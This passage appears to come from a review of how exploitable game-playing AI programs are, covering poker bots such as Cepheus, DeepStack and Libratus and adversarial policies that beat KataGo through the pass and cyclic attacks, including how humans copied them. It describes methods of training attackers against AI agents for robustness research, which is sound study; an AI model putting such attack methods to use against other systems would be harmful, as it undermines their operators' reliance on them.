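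Cepheus is exploitable for 0.986 mbb/g. To decide whether this was low enough, the team imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, always using the perfect counter-strategy. That person would play about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of a single hand is about 5 big blinds, so luck could hide an advantage of up to

1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per game

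or about 1 mbb/g. Below this threshold, even the perfect opponent has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. The team calls the game "essentially" solved because Cepheus is not an exact equilibrium, but no human could reliably tell the difference by playing it.

They also played older programs against Cepheus. All figures are losses in mbb/g.

| Program | Against a best response | Against Cepheus |
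|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than Polaris 2008 had, but was nearly twice as exploitable. CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011, but its developers chose the strategy within that abstraction that was least exploitable in the real game. This cut exploitability by about two thirds but made almost no difference to results against Cepheus. Results against an essentially perfect opponent therefore reveal little about how much a program could lose, because equilibrium play does not target mistakes.

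Cepheus is strong evidence that self-play that covers every decision can remove nearly all of a program's weaknesses. But Cepheus stores its strategy in a table, and the no-limit game is far too large for one. A neural network has to generalise to situations it has not seen.

### Local Best Response in the no-limit game

Nobody can compute exact exploitability for full no-limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced Local Best Response (LBR), a quick way to compute a lower bound. LBR is given the probability that the victim takes each action with each possible hand. Of the 1,326 two-card hands the victim could hold, LBR excludes those that conflict with its own cards and starts by treating the rest as equally likely. After each action by the victim, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. For example, if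 the victim makes a certain bet 80% of the time with a strong hand and 20% of the time with a weak one, seeing that bet multiplies the probability of each strong hand relative to each weak one by four.

LBR then chooses its own action on the simplifying assumption that nobody will bet again. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and LBR has a 50% chance of winning at showdown. Checking is worth 5. If LBR bets 10, the victim folds half the time, and the hands that call leave LBR with a 40% chance of winning. The bet is worth

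0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 6

so LBR bets. It looks only one action ahead, but it plays legal poker, so its average winnings can never exceed those of a true best response.

Lisý and Bowling tested LBR against two Hyperborean programs and against Slumbot and Act1, the runners-up in the 2016 competition. They also tested it against "Full Cards", a program with no card abstraction but very few bet sizes. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g. In the last two columns, LBR only checked or called during the first two rounds.

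| Victim | LBR only folds or calls | LBR can also bet the pot or all its chips | LBR can choose from 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

Against LBR, each of the four competition programs lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. Most of the loss came from card abstraction, since LBR won heavily even with bets that the programs' abstractions included. In the competition, Slumbot and Act1 had lost by an average of less than 20 mbb/g.

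The Full Cards results show that a failed attack can be misleading. When LBR could use only the program's own bet sizes, it lost 536 mbb/g, although a true best response with the same restriction would have won 90. When LBR could use other sizes, it won 2,403. LBR's results also depended on when it could bet. Against Hyperborean 2014, it won 4,675 if it waited until the last two rounds to bet, but only 574 if it could bet from the start, because it tended to bet before it had enough information about the victim's cards.

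LBR takes little computation compared with training an adversary, but a weak player could not copy it, because it needs the victim's exact probabilities and has to recalculate them for every possible hand. It also relies on poker-specific heuristics that, as Wang and colleagues note, do not apply to Go.

### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) replaced the precomputed strategy with search. It recalculates its strategy at every decision from the actual cards and bets, so it never has to translate an opponent's bet. It looks ahead a limited distance and uses neural networks to estimate the value of each possible hand beyond that point.

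Search is harder in poker than in Go because the right play in one part of the game can depend on what an opponent could have earned elsewhere. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin toss that only the first player sees. That player can either sell the coin, gaining an average of $0.50 on heads or losing an average of $0.50 on tails, or make the second player guess the result with a dollar at stake. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. If the sale prices for heads and tails are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the rules and stakes of the guess are the same. DeepStack handles this problem by tracking its own possible hands and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of the opponent's possible hands.

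Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks on about 11 million randomly generated poker situations. They included combinations of hands that sensible players would rarely produce, because the search might reach them. They also proved that DeepStack's exploitability approaches zero as the networks' errors shrink and the search runs longer. However, the version that played people considered only a few bet sizes, and the proof does not cover that shortcut.

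DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 492 mbb/g. Eleven of them completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of these by a statistically significant margin. LBR lost to DeepStack by at least 383 mbb/g on average in all four configurations tested. DeepStack therefore lacks the large, easily found weaknesses of the abstraction programs, or at least LBR could not reach them. The result doesn't give an upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, and Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that finding any flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

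Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm, played four of the best specialists in January 2017 and won 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands. According to *Learning to Play*, it relied on abstraction and game-theoretic algorithms rather than deep reinforcement learning. Libratus used a precomputed strategy for the early rounds. Later in each hand, it solved a more detailed version of the remaining game and calculated its responses to unexpected bets directly. It also used its opponents' bets to decide where to refine the precomputed strategy, so it could repair some gaps during the match.

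Brown and Sandholm measured the exploitability of this kind of search in smaller games. In one game, it cut exploitability from 346 mbb/g to 71. But search can also make a poker program more exploitable. In another game, a simpler search, which assumed that the opponent had followed the precomputed strategy up to that point, raised exploitability from 41 to 397.

### Whether the exploited programs had beaten top humans

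The programs' records against humans do not support the claim, sometimes based on the LBR results, that superhuman poker programs lose to simple strategies.

| Program | Record against humans | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 (limit) | Narrowly beat professionals | 235 |
| Cepheus (limit) | Won 87 mbb/g from the best fifth of regular website players | 0.986 |
| Hyperborean, Slumbot, Act1 (no-limit) | No reported win over top professionals | At least 3,302 to 5,062 |
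| DeepStack (no-limit) | Won 492 mbb/g from 33 professionals | Unknown; LBR lost |
| Libratus (no-limit) | Won 147 mbb/g from four top specialists | Unknown in the full game |

The programs that LBR beat were probably weaker than the best humans. Claudico, which also relied on abstraction, lost to four professionals by 91 mbb/g over 80,000 hands in 2015. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* cautions that even with that many hands, the result was on the edge of statistical significance, but the result gives no reason to call such programs superhuman.

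Libratus has the clearest match evidence of superhuman play. DeepStack won by a larger margin, but *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes its opponents as "non-elite" and notes that DeepStack never beat the earlier top programs. No human can beat Cepheus by more than 0.986 mbb/g on average, so it did not need a match against champions to establish its robustness.

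Polaris comes closest to supporting the claim. It beat professionals, and a best response would have won more than four times the margin that professionals aim for. (The figure of 235 is for one of Polaris's five strategies; the others ranged from 227 to 264.) But its win was narrow, which is weak evidence of superhuman play. The best response was also not a simple exploit, since finding it required complete knowledge of the strategy and a calculation over the entire game. Johanson and colleagues doubted that an opponent without this knowledge could win anything close to the full amount, even from the least exploitable program they had measured. Polaris therefore shows that a program can beat professionals while still being far from equilibrium, but it does not show that a weak player could have exploited it.

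### Exact tests of deep reinforcement learning

Cepheus uses a table, so it doesn't show whether neural networks can reach low exploitability through self-play. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tests this by calculating exploitability exactly in five games: a form of liar's dice and four versions of noughts and crosses or 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information sets, and measuring a strategy's exploitability takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

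Many researchers had assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in such games because self-play cycles through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, and had designed methods to prevent this. Across 7,000 training runs, four of those methods failed to outperform general-purpose *policy gradient* methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to better results. The general methods included a bonus for keeping choices random and a limit on how much the strategy could change at once. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons used too small a bonus for randomness. They stress that they tested only five games, one version of most methods and 10 million training steps. In preliminary experiments, exploitability kept falling for all the methods after that point, which fits the view that high exploitability is a passing stage of training.

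Later work has reduced exploitability further. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method that was more than 15% less exploitable than the alternatives while using about 5% more computation. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) addresses games in which self-play has difficulty finding the important situations. Its method changes where training games start and reaches low exploitability with a fixed amount of computation. The new starting points can bias the equilibrium the agent learns, so they need a correction.

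Even small games can be hard for neural networks. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports that Deep CFR, which replaces CFR's table with a network, nearly converged on Kuhn poker but struggled with Leduc hold'em, which has only six cards and 288 information sets. None of these benchmarks has a record of expert human play comparable to poker's, so a low score on them does not show that an agent is superhuman.

In larger games, researchers still have to train an attacker. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, the attackers' average winnings fell from about 1.0 to 0.25 units a round as Solly trained for longer. Solly may have become more robust, or the attackers' training may no longer have been good enough to find its weaknesses. *NashDreamer* (2026) includes a partial check for this. A true best response must do at least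 as well against a strategy as the strategy does against itself. In the card game Goofspiel, the average result of ten trained attackers fell below that minimum for two of the ten agents trained with one method, so those attacks must have missed a better response.

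## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The attack method that beat KataGo comes from earlier work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that control humanoid and four-legged bodies in a physics simulator. These agents had learned games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts by playing older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacking agent trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. It could observe the actions of its victim, which had stopped learning, but had no access to the victim's network.

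In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. The adversary fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner, whose network received the position of the blocker's joints, moved poorly in response. To confirm this explanation, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, ordinary position. The runner then lost more often to the normal blocker, in 78% of games, but beat the adversary in 99%.

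Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain these results. Opponents that lay limp or moved at random won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts, but less than 1% of the sumo and running games. The attack was also limited in humanoid sumo, where a wrestler that falls loses at once. The adversary knelt in the centre of the ring to stay up. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

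Wang and colleagues describe these victims as below human level, so the robot experiments did not show whether the agents lost because self-play leaves exploitable gaps or because they were not very good yet. An attack on a program far stronger than any human could distinguish between these explanations.

### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues gave their adversary *grey-box access* to KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the outputs, but could not see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. In each training game, the adversary played a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns, since learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

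The adversary searches ahead much as KataGo does, but it predicts its opponent's moves differently. An ordinary AlphaZero-style search uses the program's own network to predict both players' moves, which makes sense in self-play because the opponent is a copy. When it is KataGo's turn in the adversary's search, the adversary instead samples a move from the policy output of KataGo's network. If the sampled moves tend to leave a certain threat unanswered, the search finds lines of play in which the threat succeeds, even though a competent opponent would stop it.

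These predictions describe KataGo without search, so they underestimate KataGo's strength when it does search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's search at each simulated KataGo turn. This version's predictions are much more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move could require about 2.5 million evaluations. The main results come from the version without KataGo's search.

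The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues addressed this partly by using KataGo's training method, which also trains a network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board. A network can learn to predict these even from games it loses. The researchers also used a *curriculum* of gradually stronger opponents. The adversary first played early public versions of KataGo and moved to the next opponent whenever its win rate passed 50% or, later, 75%. The longest curriculum went through 11 versions of KataGo without search and then raised the last one's search from 2 visits to 131,072.

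The adversary's network was also much smaller than KataGo's. Evaluating a position with it took about a forty-eighth of the computation.

### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest established KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one day of computation on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so training the adversary took at most about 0.13% as much computation.

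The adversary wins by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early:

1. The adversary takes one corner of the board and lets KataGo surround most of the rest.
2. It places a few stones inside KataGo's area. A human would consider these stones dead, because KataGo could easily capture them.
3. KataGo passes without capturing them. The adversary passes too, which ends the game.
4. The automatic scoring gives a player an empty area only if the area touches none of the opponent's stones. The adversary's corner meets this condition. KataGo's much larger area touches the stray stones, so it counts for neither player, and KataGo loses.

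KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and it won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move on the board, its value output always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one pass away from losing by 86.

Many Go players would not count these games as defeats, since KataGo would have won them under human scoring. Wang and colleagues respond that KataGo lost under the rules they had configured it to use. KataGo's training varied the rules from game to game and gave the network the current rules as an input, and no ruleset was more common in training than this one. The team had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. KataGo therefore made a mistake in the game it was playing, although the same mistake would do no harm in a game between people.

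More seriously, the pass attack works only when KataGo searches very little. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. With the more compute-intensive version of its search, the adversary won 88% of games against KataGo at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and it could not beat KataGo at 32 or more. *Champion Model Is No Go*, a summary of the first version of the research, reports a higher win rate of 54% against KataGo at 64 visits, for an adversary that used 4,096. Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to normal match play. They estimate that KataGo needs about 128 visits to surpass every human, so none of these wins came against a superhuman opponent.

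KataGo without search also has trouble with much cruder opponents. A program that played random legal moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White, mostly because of White's extra points. It did badly once KataGo searched with four visits. The pass attack is not easy for people to use. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, a novice who beat the adversary could not beat KataGo by copying the adversary's strategy.

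### The cyclic attack

To stop the pass attack, Wang and colleagues hard-coded a rule that forbids KataGo from passing until its only legal moves left are inside territory it already holds permanently. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule had little effect on ordinary strength. At 2,048 visits, the defended program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original, a difference of about 27 Elo points.

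The rule created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called *seki*, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the position alone. The original KataGo passes in this situation, but the rule forces the defended version to play and lose its stones. One of the team's later adversaries learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the defended version but lost to the original.

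Another adversary, also trained against the defended program, found the cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, analysed a typical win over KataGo at 1,600 visits. The adversary opens badly, and KataGo's predicted chance of winning is already above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary starts building a small group in one quadrant, and the group looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it mostly plays near the edge, leaving the centre to KataGo.

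KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones gradually join into a ring. At move 74, the adversary starts to enclose this ring from the outside, which takes more than 100 moves. KataGo could escape at any point until move 189 and still win by a huge margin. Pelrine judged that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might find one of the saving moves. KataGo plays none of them, loses the ring, and never recovers, although the game continues for another 109 moves.

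KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture, probably because the network miscounts the liberties of a ring of stones. The adversary's predictions of the result are less confident and change much more gradually.

The objection about scoring rules does not apply to this attack. The adversary captures the ring by filling its last liberty, which removes the stones from the board under any rules. It also learned the attack against a program that could not pass early. The margins are too large for scoring conventions to affect the results. In the sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won eight games, seven of them by more than 100 points. It lost the other two by more than 150 points because it gives up most of the board to set the trap.

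The final adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of KataGo's training computation. An earlier version from the same training run, at 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already beat the defended program in 94% of games at 4,096 visits, and one at 4.7% won 65%. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of the number KataGo played. Each game took a lot of computation because KataGo had to search before every move, so running KataGo accounted for much of the computation used in the attack.

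### Win rates as KataGo searches more

The table shows how often the cyclic adversary won as KataGo's search increased. The adversary itself always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins against the original program | Adversary's wins against the program with the passing rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy output only) | 100% of 1,000 games | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
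| 1 million | 82% of 50 games | – |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games | – |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary still won 36 of 50 games, but with so few games, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 58% to 84%. The data show that more search helps KataGo, but not that 10 million visits are better than 1 million. KataGo was also slightly weaker in these games than the number of visits suggests, because the team ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish in a reasonable time, and parallel search tends to use the same number of visits less effectively.

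Wang and colleagues also examined KataGo's decisive mistakes. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. This suggests that a large but practical search would protect KataGo against that adversary.

The final adversary, which had trained against opponents with far more search, set traps that took longer to play out. The team compared 25 wins by the earlier adversary with 25 wins by the final one against KataGo at 10 million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game in the earlier adversary's wins and 8.4 moves after it in the final adversary's. A longer delay makes the danger harder to find by search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still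 chose a losing move with 1 billion visits, about 100 times as many as computer tournaments typically allow.

Partway through training, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by luring it into building a large group with few liberties, surrounding the group with stones in atari and ko fights, and capturing it when KataGo overlooked the danger. The group was usually not a ring, and this strategy won almost no games at 4,096 visits. The adversary then switched to rings, but it made the traps deep enough to beat strong search consistently only near the end of training. KataGo without search therefore had several exploitable weaknesses, and search was enough to prevent the adversary from exploiting some of them.

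### Transfer to other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary on two other Go programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at 40,000 visits and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, so it repeatedly mispredicted these programs' moves.

A 3.5% win rate sounds low, but it would be very good for a human. In the Elo system, a player who wins a fraction *p* of games against an opponent has a rating below the opponent's by

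400 × log<sub>10</sub>((1 − *p*) / *p*)

A win rate of *p* = 0.035 corresponds to a rating gap of 576 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of ELF OpenGo would be rated at least 4,395 on a scale where the world's top player stood at 3,845. An ordinary player who won 3.5% of games against it would then be rated around 3,820, close to the best human in the world. Five wins are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 1% to 8%, which corresponds to ratings from about 3,620 to 3,970, but even the lowest of these ratings would place a human among the top 100.

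The adversary's results against people imply a very different rating. It ranked around 17 kyu on a public server where GNU Go, an older program, ranks 10 or 11 kyu. One of the team's estimates puts GNU Go about 2,070 Elo points below the former champion Lee Sedol, and under the Elo system a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent is expected to win roughly one game in 100,000. The adversary is weaker than GNU Go and ELF OpenGo is stronger than Lee, so ordinary skill cannot account for the adversary's five wins in 142 games against ELF OpenGo.

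These wins show that the other programs share the weakness, but not that this adversary can beat them reliably. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's creator, Wu, recalls that the problem with rings first came to light in 2020 or 2021, and that he found it in every program he tested: Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo. Until the attack, however, nobody knew that an opponent could bring about these positions consistently.

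This is weaker evidence of a general problem than three separate failures would be, because the programs are similar. All of them combine AlphaZero-style self-play with the same broad type of neural network, so they may have inherited one flaw from a common design.

### Human players who copied the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. The Financial Times describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each set to 100,000 visits, a level at which even top professionals normally lose.

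His version of the attack starts with a group of stones for the program to surround. Once the program's stones are forming a ring, he encloses them loosely from the outside, then makes the capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring will decide the game. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* adds that he distracted the program by playing elsewhere.

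Pelrine also beat the server bot after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional who received nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or computer. *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match* reports that Shin, the world's top-ranked player, who is much stronger than Pelrine, won a three-game match 2–1 after receiving two stones from KataGo. This result gives a rough idea of the normal gap between KataGo and the best humans.

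Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and SAI. The attack is therefore a general plan that people can adapt to different opponents, not a memorised sequence that triggers a bug. Pelrine's wins after giving his opponents large handicaps suggest that a considerably weaker player could use the attack in an even game, although Pelrine had studied it closely.

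The adversary, by contrast, has hardly any skill outside its speciality. The novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also fails to finish some of its traps. In four of ten losses to KataGo that Pelrine analysed, it could have captured a ring immediately or on its next turn but let it escape. In some of these games, its search had predicted that KataGo would not defend.

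### A separate attack on AlphaZero

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero with a similar method. They also froze the victim, and their adversary used the victim's network to predict its replies. The adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They trained the adversary for only 100,000 steps, compared with 800,000 for the replica, but generating the games still took about 128 of Google's specialised AI chips, far beyond the means of most individuals.

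This victim was less clearly superhuman. The replica is proprietary and has no record against people, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from its results against other programs. Its estimated rating at 800 visits ranged from 3,174, around the top 300 players in the world, to 3,813, just below the world number one, depending on which program they used for comparison. A further estimate, based on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, put it slightly above Lee. The replica may therefore have played at any level from good professional to slightly superhuman.

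The attack on AlphaZero makes it less likely that KataGo lost because of something peculiar to its own training. But Timbers and colleagues say little about how their adversary won at Go, and it may have exploited a mistake about passing or something else. The attack on KataGo at 4,096 visits and above remains the clearest case of a strategy that takes little compute to find and reliably beats a superhuman program.

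### What the win rates measure

The cyclic adversary's win rates set lower bounds on KataGo's exploitability. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the 97.3% win rate implies that KataGo at 4,096 visits has an exploitability of at least

0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946

out of a possible 1. At 10 million visits, the 72% win rate implies at least 0.44. The 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo gives −0.93, which is useless as a bound, since exploitability is never negative. That result is informative only because such a weak player should not have won at all.

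The true figures are probably higher, because a trained attacker can miss some of what it could win. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, but Pelrine found that it had been winning five of those nine before it made a mistake. When the team let the adversary simulate more of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Timbers and colleagues also checked their method in games where the exact answer is known. In limit hold'em, against a player who acts at random, it won only about 90% of what a perfect opponent would win.

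The experiments reveal much less about how many such flaws a program has. An adversary's training rewards wins, so once it has a strategy that works, it mostly refines that strategy rather than exploring others. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack only because they had blocked the pass attack. A count of successful attacks would therefore be misleading, since two adversaries may find the same flaw while another goes unnoticed.

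Some evidence suggests that the weaknesses vary between versions of a program. Two adversaries, one trained against the newest KataGo network and the other against an older, weaker one, each did better against the network it had trained against. Reliable exploits seem to be very hard to find in ordinary use. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used either attack before they trained an adversary to look for one.

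## Why Go networks misjudge circular groups

In its defeats by the cyclic adversary, KataGo predicts an almost certain win until shortly before the capture. Wang and colleagues scored its predictions at 4,096 visits by *cross-entropy loss*, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the program gave to the actual result. A 50% prediction scores 0.69, and a 99% prediction of a win scores 4.6 if the program loses. In the games KataGo lost, its average loss stayed high until about 40 to 50 moves before the end, when it fell close to the level of ordinary self-play. (Play can continue long after the capture.) In some games, the prediction swung wildly before settling.

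The timing suggests that the network misjudges positions that contain the ring. The capture removes the ring from the board, so a search that reaches the capture probably gets a sound evaluation.

### Positions that differ by a single stone

To isolate the effect of the ring, Wang and colleagues compared positions with near-copies in which the ring was broken. They broke it by changing the colour of one stone or an adjacent pair, or by moving one stone one point. They chose changes that did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

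Wu reports a similar test in the comments under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the group inside. Because little else changed in these comparisons, they are good evidence that the closed shape itself causes the mistake.

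Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network, which processes the board in about 40 successive layers. Layer 26 has 256 *channels*, each a 19-by-19 grid of numbers called *activations*. At layer 25, the intact and broken rings produced similar activations. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs of positions, though less clearly in the pair where the ring was safe anyway. In a fourth pair, used as a control, the ring was broken in both versions, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

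The team compared nine versions of the network from successive stages of training. The last two had received adversarial training on ring positions. When the team gave the newest version and the attacked version the same ring, their activations differed mainly in the channels that also changed when the ring was broken. A similar amount of ordinary training had changed the network's response much less.

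These channels therefore respond to rings, or to something closely tied to them, but they may not cause the wrong evaluation. The adversarially trained versions already differed sharply from the others around layer 21, so the error may arise there and only show up most clearly at layer 26. A network can also contain information that has no effect on its output. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could perfectly separate illegal boards from legal ones using the activations of language models that play a board game, yet the models still produced ordinary moves on the illegal boards. A direct test would copy the layer-26 channel activations from the broken ring into the intact one and check whether the evaluation improves. Wang and colleagues suggest these channels as a target for such interventions but did not run the experiment.

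### How a local count goes wrong on a ring

KataGo's network consists mainly of *convolutions*, layers that compute each point's new value from the 3-by-3 block around it. Information therefore moves one point per layer, which Wu compares to "a game of telephone". A large group may have liberties all over the board, so the network has to add them up in local steps. Wu suggests that it learns to pass a running total along the stones in each direction.

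Four stones, A, B, C and D, lie in a row from west to east. Opposing stones leave one liberty next to each of A, C and D, and none next to B.

1. Going east, A passes 1 to B, B passes 1 to C, and C adds its own liberty and passes 2 to D.
2. Going west, D passes 1 to C, C passes 2 to B, and B passes 2 to A.
3. Each stone adds its own liberties to the totals it receives. At B, this gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and the other stones also arrive at 3, which is correct.

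The totals stop changing after three steps because there is nothing beyond A or D. The method also works on groups with branches, as long as the branches never rejoin.

In the next example, twelve stones form a square ring, again with three liberties. Stone S has no liberties of its own, and the three are next to the second, fifth and ninth stones clockwise from it. Because the ring has no end, a total passed around it returns to where it started after twelve steps and then counts the same liberties again.

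| Steps | Count at B, in the row | Count at S, in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 |
| 24 | 3 | 12 |
| 36 | 3 | 18 |

A group with 18 liberties would win almost any race to capture, while a group with three is in serious danger. To count correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity. The ring in this example is small to keep the arithmetic short. Wu thinks small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

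Large rings are so rare that Go commentators usually treat a notable one in top professional play as news. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, points out that many of these groups are alive anyway. The network's evaluation may therefore be right by luck even when its count is wrong, which further weakens the pressure on it to learn a better method.

KataGo's inputs complicate the explanation that it miscounts liberties. Wu's original paper lists markers for stones with exactly one, two or three liberties among those inputs, so the network only has to work out larger numbers for itself. Once the ring is down to three liberties, the input includes the correct number, yet KataGo often remains confident until one move before the capture. A miscount of eyes would explain this better. lightvector describes the faulty procedure as one that counts "eyes and/or liberties",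 and if it counts one eye twice, the group appears to have two eyes and therefore to be permanently safe.

KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing, where a strict count would end at the gap. The network may treat stones that could easily connect as already connected. Wu is more than 70% confident that convolutions and scarce data are the main reason for the failure, even if the details are wrong. Nobody has yet located the counting procedure inside a network.

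### The two-headed dragon

The usual rule for telling real eyes from false ones also fails on rings. A *false eye* looks like an eye, but the group will eventually have to fill it in to save some of its stones. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it.

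The rule works because an opponent who controls those points can usually cut off the stones on one side of the eye. Once the eye is those stones' last liberty, the owner has to fill it to save them. In a shape called the *two-headed dragon*, the stones loop around and meet at two such eyes. The stones on each side border both eyes, so they always have a second liberty and the owner never has to fill either eye. The group is therefore alive even though both eyes fail the usual test.

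This rule would make a network underrate a circular group, whereas double counting would make it overrate one. The errors therefore need not go in a consistent direction that developers could correct by lowering the estimate for every circular group, and the network has to evaluate each group individually.

Circular groups also confuse people. Wu mentions that players sometimes ask why such a group is not dead, but says they usually understand quickly after an explanation. A person can go back to the rule that a group dies only when it loses its last liberty, then check the board point by point and remember where the count began. The network has a fixed number of layers, and training gives it moves and results without reasons. Because the person also gets an explanation, the comparison is not purely about learning from examples. It does show that the concept is simple and that the network's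 difficulty is not a sign of great depth in the game.

### Three candidate causes

Wang's team wondered whether to blame convolutions or AlphaZero-style training. Tseng and colleagues add a third possibility, deep learning in general.

| Candidate cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Convolutions handle long-range structure badly | A network that connects distant points directly should judge rings well |
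| Self-play supplies too few rings | Training on enough rings should remove the mistake |
| Deep learning generalises poorly from examples | Unfamiliar kinds of ring should still cause mistakes after training on many others, whatever the architecture |

Convolutions cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, which connects distant points directly, and it also lost to a cyclic attack. Architecture still seems to affect how bad the problem is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that had the same number of blocks but included transformer layers. Both had learned from a million games between strong human players. Each network played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board. The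 convolutional network lost 70% of the games, and the mixed one lost 24%.

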